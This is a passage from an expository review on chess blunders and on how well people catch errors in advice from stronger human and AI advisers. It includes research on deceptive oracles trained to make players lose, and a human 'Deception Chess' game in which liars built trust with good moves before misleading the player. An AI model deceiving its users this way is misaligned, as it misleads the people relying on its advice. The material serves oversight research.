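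More recent work also finds that very severe time pressure has a clear effect. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) trained models to imitate human moves, with and without clock information. When players were critically short of time, averaging 1.2 seconds per move, the model without clock information played too well, losing 14.9 centipawns less per move than the humans it was imitating. The model with clock information came within 1.4 centipawns of the human loss per move.

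The curve shows the time a player had left, not the time spent on the move, so its flat part doesn't show that people gain nothing from thinking for longer than a few seconds. In a three-minute game, a player with a minute left still has to save most of it for later moves. In a much larger set of online endgames, described below, the median player had 22 seconds left and spent about one second on the move.

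### Why longer thought goes with more errors

Anderson and colleagues also found that players who spent longer thinking blundered more. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022) compared more than 80,000 moves by professionals with Stockfish's choices and likewise found that faster decisions were better. The moves came from about 1,600 tournament games in which each player had at least two hours and a rating of at least 2500.

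Thinking does not have to do any harm to produce this result, because players decide for themselves when to think. Suppose someone faces 800 easy positions and 200 hard ones. In an easy position, a quick move is wrong 2% of the time and a slow one 1%. In a hard position, a quick move is wrong 30% of the time and a slow one 20%. Longer thought therefore helps everywhere. But the player senses which positions are hard, and thinks for a long time about 160 of them and only 80 of the easy ones:

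| | Easy positions | Hard positions | Expected errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick moves | 720 | 40 | 26.4 | 3.5% |
| Slow moves | 80 | 160 | 32.8 | 13.7% |

Slow moves are wrong about four times as often as quick ones, even though slowing down would have improved every quick move.

Sunde and colleagues found that players thought longer when there were more moves to consider and when the best move was only slightly better than the second best. Faster decisions were still better after the researchers accounted for these measures of difficulty and the time left. They explain this with a model in which people gather evidence about their options until they are confident enough to choose, so a quick decision means that the evidence was clear early on.

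Even comparing decisions in the same position does not control for how difficult the position is for each player. Anderson and colleagues made this comparison and still found more blunders after longer thought. But a position that one player knows by heart can be new to another, who is then more likely both to stop and think and to get it wrong.

The same selection can also hide a benefit of having more time left. In the professional games, Sunde and colleagues found better moves among players with more time left only when they compared decisions that had taken equally long. Players with plenty of time spend more of it, and they spend it on moves they are unsure about. Park found a similar pattern in the openings with a reproducible skew, where players on the side humans tend to do worse with took 67% longer over their next move than players on the other side.

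Players influence which positions they face. According to *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025), people with little time lose more accuracy on complex decisions and therefore tend to choose safer continuations. If so, players short of time face easier positions than they otherwise would, and a simple comparison of error rates underestimates the effect of time pressure.

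An experimenter has to assign extra time at random to measure its effect. Finding more errors in the slowest reviews of AI outputs is therefore no reason to hurry the reviewers, because the slow reviews may mostly be of hard items.

### How well blunders can be predicted

Anderson and colleagues compared the three factors directly by training a model to predict whether an amateur had blundered. They selected decisions from the 320,000 most frequent positions so that half were blunders, which means random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

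| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Time left | 53% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Blunder potential | 73% |
| All measures of the position's difficulty | 75% |
| Difficulty, ratings and time together | 75% |

Adding ratings or time to the measures of difficulty did not improve the model's accuracy. For elite players, the difficulty measures gave 77% accuracy, and adding ratings again did not improve it.

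The additional measures of difficulty concern the opponent's possible replies. A blunder that throws away a win is hard to recognise if most replies would give the win back, because only a few replies punish it. In positions with only one sound move, players blundered more often when the wrong moves were hard to punish, but the relationship was reversed in positions with only one blunder, and the researchers could not say why. With the numbers of legal moves and blunders held constant, information about the replies still gave 70% accuracy on average in predicting blunders, so two positions with the same blunder potential can differ a good deal in difficulty.

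Skill became a useful predictor of blunders again when the position was held constant. The researchers made separate predictions for each of the 25 positions with more than 500 recorded blunders. Ratings alone gave 62% accuracy, time alone 54%, and the two together 63%. Holding the position constant removes the differences in difficulty that had outweighed the other factors, except for differences in what each player happens to know about the position.

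People can also partly tell where others will go wrong. In an online quiz, 720 participants saw pairs of positions, with the ratings and the clocks, and were asked in which one White had blundered. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the model on the same kind of pairs. The comparison is unfair to the participants because the model relied mainly on the blunder potential, which is calculated from the tablebase's correct answers and which participants didn't see.

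For the same reason, nobody can calculate blunder potential for an AI output whose correctness is unknown. A more useful predictor would have to recognise difficult items without the answer. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tried this for whole chess games as part of the Maia project, which builds models that imitate human players. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, according to Stockfish and the results of past games. They excluded the fastest games and any moves played with less than 30 seconds remaining.

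A neural network that received only the board predicted these blunders with 67.7% accuracy, again on a balanced test. When it also received the players' ratings, the share of time remaining and the engine's evaluation of the position, it reached 71.7%. Part of that four-point gain comes from the evaluation, so skill and time do not account for all of it. These figures are not directly comparable with those for endgames, because the positions and the definition of a blunder are different.

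Predicting a group's blunders was easier than predicting an individual's. For positions that had occurred more than ten times, the best network predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than 10% of players had blundered. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest that grouping decisions reduces noise. A player may blunder through inattention, which can't be predicted from the board, but such lapses partly average out over many players. Most of these positions come from the beginning or end of a game, because positions in the middle rarely recur.

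Models trained to predict the most likely human move are less suited to predicting human blunders. When the researchers tested their move-prediction models on the blunder task, the networks built for that task did far better. *Otter* (2026) describes a newer model that uses the clock and the preceding moves, and reports that the model still predicts too few blunders. In any position most players make a reasonable move, so a model trained on the usual choice learns little about the rare bad ones. Using such a model in place of human participants would underestimate their error rate.

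### What makes a winning move hard to find

Blunder potential depends only on how many moves are good and bad, not on how hard the good ones are to recognise. Salant and Spenkuch (2024) measured that difficulty for each good move in *Complexity and Satisficing*. Their data contain about 227 million endgame decisions by roughly 237,000 experienced players on Lichess, all from positions with both winning and non-winning moves. On average, 15.5 of the 20.6 legal moves won. Players failed to choose a winning move about 6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice.

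The researchers measured a move's complexity by its depth, the number of moves until checkmate if both sides play as well as possible, and its width, the number of replies it leaves the opponent. Players were 13.9 percentage points less likely to choose a winning move if its depth was one standard deviation (about 18 moves) greater. A one-standard-deviation increase in width, with depth held constant, lowered the chance by 3.9 points. Players made mistakes more often in positions where even the simplest winning move was deep or wide.

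Salant and Spenkuch also found that when one winning move was more complex, players chose the other winning moves more often. This is what one would expect if people go through the moves and stop at the first that seems good enough, which psychologists call satisficing. If players instead compared all the moves they were considering, they would sometimes overrate a winning move that was hard to evaluate, and so choose the other winning moves less often. The researchers could reject this second account for more than 80% of players with at least 1,000 decisions in the data.

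### Errors in the rest of the game

For positions with more than six pieces, researchers have to rely on an engine's estimates. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, analysed 726,120 positions from 208 tournaments with four different engines. They measured each error as the difference in value between the engine's preferred move and the player's move. With all four engines, the average error grew as the game became more one-sided, and it grew faster for players who were behind.

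Players may make larger errors in lopsided positions because they perceive differences in value relative to the total, so that half a pawn looks small to someone who is already five pawns ahead. Or they may sensibly take more care when the game is close, because an error then affects the result most. Regan and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by looking at games between players at least 150 rating points apart, where the weaker player needs an advantage of about a pawn to have even chances. If the second explanation were right, errors should have been smallest around that point. Errors were actually smallest when the position itself was level, whoever the opponent was, which favours the first explanation. The researchers describe this as only a partial test.

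They also found that having to move is a slight disadvantage for people. In positions with the same evaluation, players scored 2 to 3% lower when it was their turn than when it was their opponent's. There was no such difference in games between computers. The likely reason is that the player to move has the first chance to make a large mistake, which happened on nearly 4% of moves.

In Go, another board game in which programs now outplay people, a fixed cut-off for errors can be badly misleading when one side is far ahead. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) counts a move as an error if it loses more than three points according to the program KataGo. By that count, professionals erred on 5% of moves and AI players on 21%. But a program that maximises its chance of winning has no reason to protect its margin once it is safely ahead. In positions where the result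 was still open, the AI error rate fell to 2.1%, less than half that of the professionals. The professionals' error rate rose from almost zero in the opening to nearly 15% in the endgame. The paper suggests complexity, fatigue and time pressure as reasons, though some of the increase may come from the same fault in the measure.

Regan and colleagues found further evidence that people influence how difficult their decisions are. They compared games between computers with games between teams of humans and computers, in which the humans made the final decisions. The teams' games contained more forcing positions, where one move clearly stands out. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate that a player rated 2500 would agree with the engine's first choice in 54.5% of the teams' positions and 50.0% of the computers' positions. The difference remained when they excluded positions after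 move 60. An error rate from real games therefore applies to positions that the players helped create, whereas someone evaluating AI outputs usually can't influence what they evaluate next.

### From choosing a move to judging one

In the chess data, error rates clearly depend on the position. But a blunder rate measures how often players choose a wrong move themselves, and it cannot be converted into the rate at which they would accept a wrong move from an AI.

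In the earlier position with 20 legal moves, 8 of them blunders, a player who recognises just two of the 12 sound moves and cannot judge the other 18 can avoid blundering by playing one of those two. But if the same player accepts any AI recommendation they cannot fault, they will accept all 8 blunders when shown them, a miss rate of 100%. Conversely, a person may be able to refute every bad move they are shown but overlook the danger when they have two seconds to find a move themselves.

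An experiment by Salant and Spenkuch comes closer to evaluation. They showed 3,966 online players a series of endgame positions, each with one highlighted move, and asked whether that move won, drew or lost. The full series had 25 positions, though not everyone finished. The median participant answered 15 correctly, while guessing on all 25 would give about 8. Participants made more errors on deeper and wider moves, and these same features make good moves hard to choose.

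The error rate was around 40%, compared with 6% in real games, but the two tasks differ in several ways. Participants chose among three answers, each correct equally often, whereas about 70% of the moves available in the real games were winning ones. Participants also had to judge whichever move the researchers had highlighted, while a player can ignore a move that is too complicated and choose a simpler one. Each participant had between 5 and 45 seconds per position, assigned at random, so the researchers could measure the effect of time without the selection problem, but they left that analysis for later work.

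Even this experiment omits features that matter when people evaluate AI outputs. The highlighted moves came without supporting arguments, and nobody claimed that a strong player or program had recommended them. They were also a sample of legal moves, many of which no competent player would consider, whereas a capable model's wrong answers are more likely to be plausible. Blunder potential does not measure how tempting each blunder is. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) classified 84 groups of chess studies published since 2023 and found less research on whether players know when they are likely to be wrong, or on how people and AI systems work together, than on how players assess positions and choose moves.

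## Judging another's chess advice and commentary

Chess can test how well people evaluate advice if players have to say whether a move recommended by a stronger adviser is sound. When a tablebase covers the position, researchers can score each answer, counting an accepted blunder as a miss and the rejection of a move that keeps the best available result as a false alarm. Players have to state their judgment because researchers can't infer it from the moves played. A player who turns down a sound recommendation and plays another sound move has made no mistake, and may not have thought the recommendation was wrong.

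### Truthful and deceptive oracles

Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed building oracles, AI systems that can only send and receive messages, to advise chess players. Each player would get one oracle at random, trained either to help them win or to make them lose. Both kinds would be far better at chess than the player. The player would know the odds of getting each kind but not which one they had. The odds would be bad enough that always following the advice would be worse than always ignoring it.

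The plan was to train AI programs as the two oracles, the advised player and the opponent, and later have people take the player's place. The main result would be the probability of a helpful oracle below which the player does best to ignore the oracle altogether. A threshold of 40% would be a worse sign for handling a superhuman adviser than a threshold of 20%.

People sometimes follow advice without having judged it. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors and the oracle knows which. A guess wins 10% of the time. If the oracle has a 20% chance of being helpful, following it wins at least 20% of the time, even for someone who can't evaluate its advice. A player in a nearly lost position is in much the same situation. To see whether the advice changes anything, Miller and colleagues suggest that players commit to a move before seeing the advice, and then play either that move or one the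 oracle recommended.

A deceptive oracle would need to know how people see chess as well as how to play it, since its bad moves have to look good until the opponent refutes them. People may trust a helpful oracle's best advice least, because perfect endgame play can look very strange to them. A deceptive oracle could also give any argument that a helpful one could. The paper is a proposal and contains no experiment.

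### Deception Chess

Members of an online forum tried a version with people as the advisers, which they called Deception Chess. A weak player took advice from three stronger players during a game against a computer. One adviser was honest, and the other two were secretly trying to make the player lose. The organiser managed to run only two games.

In the first game, the participants' strengths ranged very roughly from 800 or 900 to 1500 or 1600 on the US federation's scale, a smaller gap than the organiser wanted. The advised player won without working out whom to trust, and at the end gave one of the two liars a 70% chance of being the honest adviser. At one point the honest adviser supported a queen move, and a liar called it a plot to get the queen trapped. The player believed the liar, whose objection turned out to be correct. Later the honest adviser recommended a pawn advance, thinking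 it led to a simple won endgame, but it looked like a sacrifice and everyone distrusted it.

The advisers' comments afterwards explain some of this. The liars spent the first half of the game recommending mostly good moves to gain trust, which left them little time to do damage. One of them also kept recommending a king move that everyone else thought was terrible. Backing down would have looked suspicious, because an honest adviser would know the other two were lying and would not be swayed by them. The honest adviser wondered whether safer-looking moves would have been better to recommend than good moves that looked suspicious.

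The second player was new to chess, and the advisers were rated roughly 1900 on Chess.com. The player lost, and the decisive mistake was capturing a rook, which allowed the opponent to take the queen. One of the liars had recommended the capture and the honest adviser had called it a horrible blunder, but time was running out. The honest adviser also had a harder job than in the first game, because a beginner could not follow more than a move or two of analysis. The advisers argued from general principles instead, which the liars could do equally well.

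The beginner also had trouble with chess notation. When the advisers recommended advancing the h-pawn one square, the player advanced the g-pawn instead. The organiser considered such slips a flaw in the experiment, but a commenter objected that people who depend on experts do make them and that good advisers have to prevent them. The objection is fair if the question is whether advisers can get a beginner safely through a game. For measuring misses, however, the slip is noise, because the player accepted the advice and then failed to carry it out.

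One win in two games gives a 95% interval for the win rate of about 9% to 91% (Wilson's method). The two games also differed in the player, the advisers, the gap in skill and the opponent, so nothing can be concluded from comparing them. Even a hundred games would be an inefficient way to count misses, because the result also depends on the opponent's mistakes. In the first game, the computer gave away a pawn for nothing and blundered again a move later. Players can also learn from how earlier advice turned out, which makes lying harder. One commenter suggested instead using single positions where strong players agree on the right move but weak players find it unclear.

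### Checking what an AI writes about chess

Language models can also explain a move in words, but their explanations often include false claims. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) split AI commentary into small claims and had GPT-5.4 check each one with chess tools, including Stockfish. By this measure, 22.0% of GPT-5.4's own claims were wrong when it wrote without tools, and 9.2% when it wrote with tools.

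To find out how reliable the AI judge was, the researchers gave 50 of the claims to four people with Lichess ratings between 1800 and 2200, who saw the board and the engine's analysis but not the AI judge's verdicts. The researchers deliberately chose a sample in which the AI judge had rejected 70% of the claims. Pairs of raters agreed with each other on 73 to 91% of the claims, and each rater agreed with the AI judge on 69 to 83%.

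That is less agreement than it seems. If two people each reject 80% of claims at random, they will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The statistic kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Kappa for the four people together was 0.285, so fairly strong players often disagreed about whether a statement was true, even with an engine's analysis in front of them. Some of the disagreement may come from the scoring, because people could also answer "mostly correct" and the researchers counted that as a rejection.

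The four people caught errors that the AI judge missed. Each person agreed with 83 to 94% of the judge's rejections but only 14 to 57% of its acceptances. All four rejected 29 of the claims with high confidence. The AI judge had accepted 21% of these, and it accepted 48% without tools.

These miss rates are for the AI, and they treat people's judgments as correct. The study gives no miss rate for the people because it had no independent check on which claims were true. An engine cannot always provide one, because someone has to interpret its output, so an answer key is much harder to build for commentary than for moves. For example, one commentary claimed that White "cannot prevent" a certain knight move. GPT-5.4 found that the knight move was still legal after several White replies and marked the claim false, although this finding supported the claim. To a chess player, "cannot prevent"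 means that every way of preventing the move would weaken White's position too much.

### Experiments with chess advice

The economists Renaud Foucart and Maya Jalloul found in an experiment that most tournament chess players stuck to their first idea when they received expert advice. According to Lancaster University's *Why don't we listen to experts?*, weaker players lost the most by doing this, and the strongest players were the most likely to follow advice that helped them. *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*, an earlier version of the study, argues that entrants in an official tournament are more like professionals receiving advice in their own field than typical laboratory subjects are. The players' main error was rejecting good advice, which is closer to a false alarm than to a miss.

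Expertise had a different effect in an online experiment with an AI decision aid. *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf, 2022) reports that people who knew more about the subject trusted the aid less. The two results are compatible, because experts could be both more suspicious of every recommendation (a lower threshold for rejecting) and better at recognising the good ones (higher sensitivity). Separating these effects requires measuring how often people accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

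People also adjust their reliance on an adviser to its skill, though not very well. In the experiment in *When Do Humans Heed AI Agents' Advice?*, participants proposed a move in a game, saw an AI agent's recommendation and then made their final move. The agent had little, moderate or extensive training. Participants relied too little on the less skilled agents. They relied uncritically on the most skilled one, so their results improved at first and then levelled off.

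Several other chess studies either gave players almost no wrong advice or did not record their judgments of the advice. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* describes an experiment with about 300 players from 55 countries, 36 of them with master titles. At critical moments, the AI either showed players the best move or told them only that the moment was important. The advice was extremely accurate, so players had almost no wrong recommendations to catch. Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, gave players endgame recommendations based on Stockfish, some with written reasons, and measured whether their play improved.

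In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) had 20 players play 600 games that began just after a recommended move, so nobody could refuse it. Players rated below 2000 got worse results after Stockfish's move than after one chosen by a model that predicts how people of their strength will continue. The researchers had picked positions where they expected a large difference. In simulations from random positions, the difference was only about two percentage points for players rated 800 and 0.3 points for those rated 2400. Still, a player who declines the engine's move because they could not handle what follows may be deciding sensibly. An experimenter who wants to count errors should therefore ask whether the move is sound, not whether the player would play it.

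Ciancarini and Pareschi found only seven studies, out of the 84 groups they classified, that evaluated how well people and AI systems complement each other, and none of these was about language models. Their classification does not distinguish between an AI improving a person's play and the pair playing better than the AI alone, though the first can happen without the second. They also point out that when the AI is much stronger, a person who can overrule it has few chances to improve its choices and many to make them worse.

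A calculation shows how hard it is for the pair to beat a strong adviser. Suppose the adviser is right 95% of the time, and the evaluator has a miss rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 20%. After rejecting a recommendation, the evaluator plays a move of their own, which is sound with probability *q*. If *q* does not depend on whether the recommendation was wrong, then

share of sound moves = 0.95 × (0.80 + 0.20*q*) + 0.05 × 0.70*q* = 0.76 + 0.225*q*.

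This exceeds 95% only if *q* is above about 84%. An evaluator who catches 70% of the adviser's blunders therefore still makes the result worse in positions so hard that they would choose a wrong move themselves more than about 16% of the time.

### A design for counting misses

The chess research has not shown whether the factors that predict blunders also predict misses. An experiment with tablebase positions could test this. The plan below uses 160 positions with at most six pieces, and in each one the player to move can force a win. Half have a blunder potential near 0.3 and half near 0.8.

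Each position gets two possible recommendations, one that keeps the win and one that gives it up. The wrong one has to be tempting, and a randomly chosen blunder is often absurd. Hebbar and colleagues found tempting mistakes for 100 positions by using a model of human play to predict them, and paired each with the engine's best move. Here the two recommendations should also be about equally popular with human players, and the match should be equally close at both levels of blunder potential. Otherwise, evaluators could score well just by accepting whatever looks normal.

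The evaluators are 180 players, 60 each with ratings near 1200, 1600 and 2000. Each sees 80 of the positions once, with the wrong recommendation in half of them, and answers whether the move keeps the win. They have 10 seconds for half the positions and 60 seconds for the other half, assigned at random. Half the evaluators in each rating group read that the adviser is a club player, and the others that it is a program stronger than any human. Nobody learns the share of wrong recommendations or gets feedback, because either would weaken the effect of the description. (The descriptions are false for at least some participants, who should hear so afterwards. Using real advisers of different strengths would avoid this, but then the recommendations would differ as well.)

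A separate group of players with the same ratings chooses moves in the same positions, under the same time limits and without advice.

| Comparison | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Wrong and correct recommendations in the same position | How well evaluators can tell them apart |
| Blunder potential of 0.3 and 0.8 | Whether people also accept more blunders where players make more of them |
| Ratings of 1200, 1600 and 2000 | Whether skill matters more or less for judging moves than for choosing them |
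| 10 and 60 seconds | What extra time does when evaluators cannot decide for themselves where to spend it |
| Club player and superhuman program | What the belief about the adviser does when the recommendations are identical |
| Judging and choosing | Whether a blunder rate can stand in for a miss rate |

The comparison of blunder potentials is the most informative because there are good reasons to expect either result. In Anderson and colleagues' simple model, amateurs blunder more often in positions with a high blunder potential only because there are more blunders to pick. An evaluator judging a single move doesn't have to choose among those blunders, so if the model is right about why people blunder, the miss rate should hardly change. If the miss rate rises along with the blunder rate, positions with many blunders must also make each move harder to judge.

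The adviser's description could raise the miss rate by making evaluators more willing to accept advice or by making them worse at telling good moves from bad ones. Suppose evaluators who think the adviser is a club player have a miss rate and a false alarm rate of 30% each, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 1.05. If those who think it is a superhuman program have a miss rate of 45% and a false alarm rate of 18%, their sensitivity is almost the same, at 1.04, and they are only more willing to accept advice. If their miss rate is 45% and their false alarm rate is still 30%, their sensitivity is only 0.65, which suggests that they looked at the moves less carefully. The two cases call for different remedies, and the miss rate alone cannot distinguish them.

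The size of the experiment follows from the uncertainty formula given earlier. If miss rates again average 40% and vary by 30 percentage points between positions and 10 between people, the difference in miss rates between the two levels of blunder potential has a standard error of about 5 points. Nearly all of that error comes from the choice of positions, so adding evaluators would barely reduce it. The comparisons of ratings and descriptions use the same positions on both sides, so their standard errors are about 2 points. For each position, only 15 evaluators per rating group judge the wrong recommendation, which is too few to identify positions where stronger evaluators do worse, as stronger players did in some endgames. Finding those would take a second experiment with far fewer positions and many more evaluators for each.

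## Deferring to a model that is usually right

People who evaluate a language model often believe, often correctly, that it knows more than they do and is usually right. When they cannot check an answer, agreeing with it gives them the best chance of being right. Someone who always agrees is right as often as the model is, but misses every error.

Disagreeing improves on this only under a demanding condition. On a question with two possible answers, rejecting the model's answer means choosing the other one, so every wrong answer rejected is a gain and every right answer rejected is a loss. If *b* is the base rate of errors, an evaluator beats simple agreement only when

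(1 − miss rate) / false alarm rate > (1 − *b*) / *b*.

If a model is right 75% of the time, an evaluator has to reject wrong answers at more than three times the rate they reject right ones to be more accurate than someone who accepts every answer. If the model is right 95% of the time, they have to reject wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate they reject right ones.

Suppose an evaluator with a sensitivity (d′) of 1 always chooses the threshold that makes them right as often as possible:

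| Model's accuracy | Evaluator's accuracy | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 77.7% | 73% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 96% |
| 95% | 95.0% | 99% |

The evaluator is equally good at telling wrong answers from right ones in all three rows. But as the model gets better, any given suspicion is more likely to be a false alarm, so the evaluator acts on fewer suspicions and eventually adds almost nothing.

### Automation bias and confirmation bias

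This evaluator weighs the evidence correctly, but real people may not. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to information that contradicts it, so someone with this bias may never look for an error. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest. Someone with this bias who does look for an error may still count every supporting detail in the answer's favour and explain away whatever does not fit.

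People can defer to a model without having either bias. An evaluator who knows only that the model is right 75% of the time, and is therefore 75% confident in its answer, has reasoned correctly. An evaluator is biased if they are more confident than the model's record and the other evidence justify. Researchers can't tell from a single accepted error whether the evaluator was biased, so they have to track how people's confidence changes as they learn more.

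### Why people with a model beat the model alone

In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people seemed to score higher than they would have by always accepting the model's answers. They scored 75% on the exam questions with the model's help, while the model's best score on its own was 66%. On the other task, they had five minutes to answer questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words. They scored 49% alone and 77% with the model, whose best score on its own was 67%.

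On the exam questions, some participants said they asked the model for individual facts and definitions before asking for an answer, and some said they restarted the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself. They reported learning to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On the story questions, participants said they asked for quotations and looked them up in the text.

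Recchia and colleagues later analysed the transcripts and suggested a simpler explanation for the results on the exam questions: participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages per question when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. One might expect the opposite if questioning the model were the main reason people succeeded. They did best on questions where they didn't consult the model at all. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

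The message counts are weak evidence by themselves, because people probably ask more about questions they find hard, just as chess players think longer about difficult moves. But a rough calculation shows that the simple strategy could be enough. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the others scores about 57%, which is what participants scored alone. The model also scored 57% when asked directly. If the person takes its answer to every question they don't know, their expected score is

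0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 75%.

This equals the participants' actual score, even though the person in the calculation detects no errors. The calculation somewhat favors the strategy, because it assumes that the model is equally accurate on questions the person knows and doesn't know the answer to.

On the exam questions, combining participants' answers by a confidence-weighted vote raised accuracy by 9 points when people worked alone but by less than 3 when they had the model, as one would expect if they had all taken the same wrong answers from it. On the story questions, voting added 1 point without the model and 9 with it, so participants' errors there seem to have been more independent. Recchia and colleagues found no link between message counts and accuracy on the story questions either. Looking up quotations may have helped participants check the model, though the results cover only four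 of the five people who did the task.

The help also made participants too confident. On the exam questions, Bowman and colleagues found that average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. When the weighted vote's confidence was at its maximum of 99%, its answer was right 81% of the time.

If people succeed by supplying knowledge the model lacks, their advantage will shrink as models learn more. A fairer test of people's judgment therefore needs questions they cannot answer by themselves.

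### Questioning the model about unfamiliar subjects

Recchia and colleagues tested 192 people recruited online. Each person answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban. The researchers had recorded an AI model's answers beforehand and chose the questions so that the model was right on exactly three of each participant's four. They told participants only that the model was right most of the time.

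Participants gave a probability for each option, questioned GPT-3.5 in a chat window, and then gave a final probability. The instructions recommended the methods that had seemed to work for Bowman and colleagues' participants. Half the participants also read a model-written argument for each of the two options before the chat.

Participants were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% after it. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always chosen the model's recorded answer, and the difference between 71% and 75% is statistically significant.

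Recchia and colleagues measured changes of belief in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability a person gives to an answer. Belief moved towards the model's recorded answer by 1.51 on average when that answer was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone starting at 50% would move to 82% in the first case and 69% in the second. A person who knew only that the model is right three times in four should move to 75% in both. Participants could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but a typical participant still came to favour the wrong answer when the model was wrong.

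Every participant had one question on which the model's recorded answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants still answered it correctly. The remaining 62% only approximates a miss rate, because participants gave their own answers. The overall accuracy implies that they rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. They rejected wrong answers about twice as often as right ones, but needed a ratio of more than three to one to be more accurate than if they had always agreed with the model. These rates correspond to a sensitivity of about 0.6.

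Recchia and colleagues read all 72 of the successful conversations:

| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The participant drew out contradictions, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both | 40 |
| The model supported the right answer during the chat, unlike in its recorded answer | 20 |
| The participant learned nothing useful | 6 |
| The participant apparently chose the opposite of what they meant | 4 |
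| The participant asked an outside source | 1 |
| The participant already knew the answer | 1 |

Only the first row shows people overcoming a wrong answer by questioning the model, and it covers 21% of the cases in which the recorded answer was wrong. In the second row, participants could succeed by agreeing with what the model told them. Looking for contradictions also depends on the model being inconsistent, so it would not expose a model whose errors were consistent or one that was skilled at deceiving people.

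Participants who read arguments for both options were 73% accurate overall, not significantly better than the 69% for those who did not. However, the readers were more accurate on questions where the model's recorded answer was wrong, and their beliefs moved less towards the model's answers in general (by 1.07 instead of 1.60). The researchers had not planned these last two comparisons in advance, so the benefit needs confirmation.

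The participants who did not read both arguments gave better-calibrated probabilities but were no more accurate. They were more confident in the model, which was usually right, so deferring to it improved their score on a measure that averages over all questions.

The researchers also told half of the participants about a possible £6 bonus, but this had no detectable effect. Nobody earned the bonus, which required questioning the model in a way that raised an AI's accuracy by at least 10 points when the AI imitated that approach on other questions. This reward was too indirect to show much about what would happen if evaluators were paid for each error they caught.

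### Researching the model's answer online

In their main study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and access to outside evidence. They paid 106 freelancers $17.50 per question to work through 48 questions each over several weeks, with 12 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. For each question, participants gave a probability, read a long answer by GPT-4, gave a second probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final probability. They were not allowed to use other AI systems. GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions.

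About half of the participants also received six research questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. They scored no better than the others (73% compared with 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance). For the 12 questions the model got wrong, experts judged only 39% of its suggested research questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Research made both groups even more confident in the model's wrong answers. Participants' notes suggest one reason. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI was right. Another did not understand the legal question well enough to decide and chose the model's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct".

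Finding no contradiction can be a good reason to become more confident. Suppose a search turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and, through some misunderstanding, for 5% of right ones. Someone who is 75% confident in an answer and finds no contradiction should then become 80% confident, while someone who finds one should drop to 33%. For wrong answers, average confidence should therefore fall:

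0.70 × 80% + 0.30 × 33% = 66%.

Good reasoning can therefore make someone more confident in one wrong answer. But Recchia and colleagues found a rise in average confidence across all the wrong answers, which is harder to reconcile with good reasoning. They attribute the rise to confirmation bias, since participants may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims, even claims that did not settle the question. However, only 12 questions had wrong answers, and the online material about some of them may have been misleading, which may also be why GPT-4 got them wrong.

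Participants' scores also suggest that they mostly followed the model. In the group without the suggested research questions, individual scores had a standard deviation of only 4 percentage points. If each person had an independent 75% chance of getting each question right, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points. Scores this similar are expected when most people give the same answers, right or wrong.

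Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as the others, but with a standard deviation of 12 points. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Perhaps seeing the model's answers brought both the weakest and the best participants to the model's own level. If so, the people most capable of finding errors lose the most from seeing its answer first. The comparison is only suggestive, because these ten people were recruited separately instead of being assigned at random.

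### Experiments that vary the model's reliability

All participants in these studies evaluated a model that was right three times in four, so the results cannot show how a model's reliability affects the miss rate. More recent experiments have varied how often the model is right, or what people learn about its past accuracy.

Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes work by Shaw and Nave on what they call cognitive surrender, which means uncritically accepting an AI's answers instead of reasoning for oneself. Participants could consult a chatbot while solving reasoning problems, and the researchers secretly controlled whether it was right. According to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, the 359 participants in one experiment followed the chatbot's advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong.

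If these figures are treated as a false alarm rate of 7.3% and a miss rate of 79.8%, sensitivity is about 0.62. This is almost the same as in Recchia and colleagues' first study, where people missed fewer errors. By this measure, Shaw and Nave's participants were no worse at telling good answers from bad ones, but were more willing to accept answers overall. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the tasks were different and Shaw and Nave's figures cover only the problems on which people chose to consult the chatbot.

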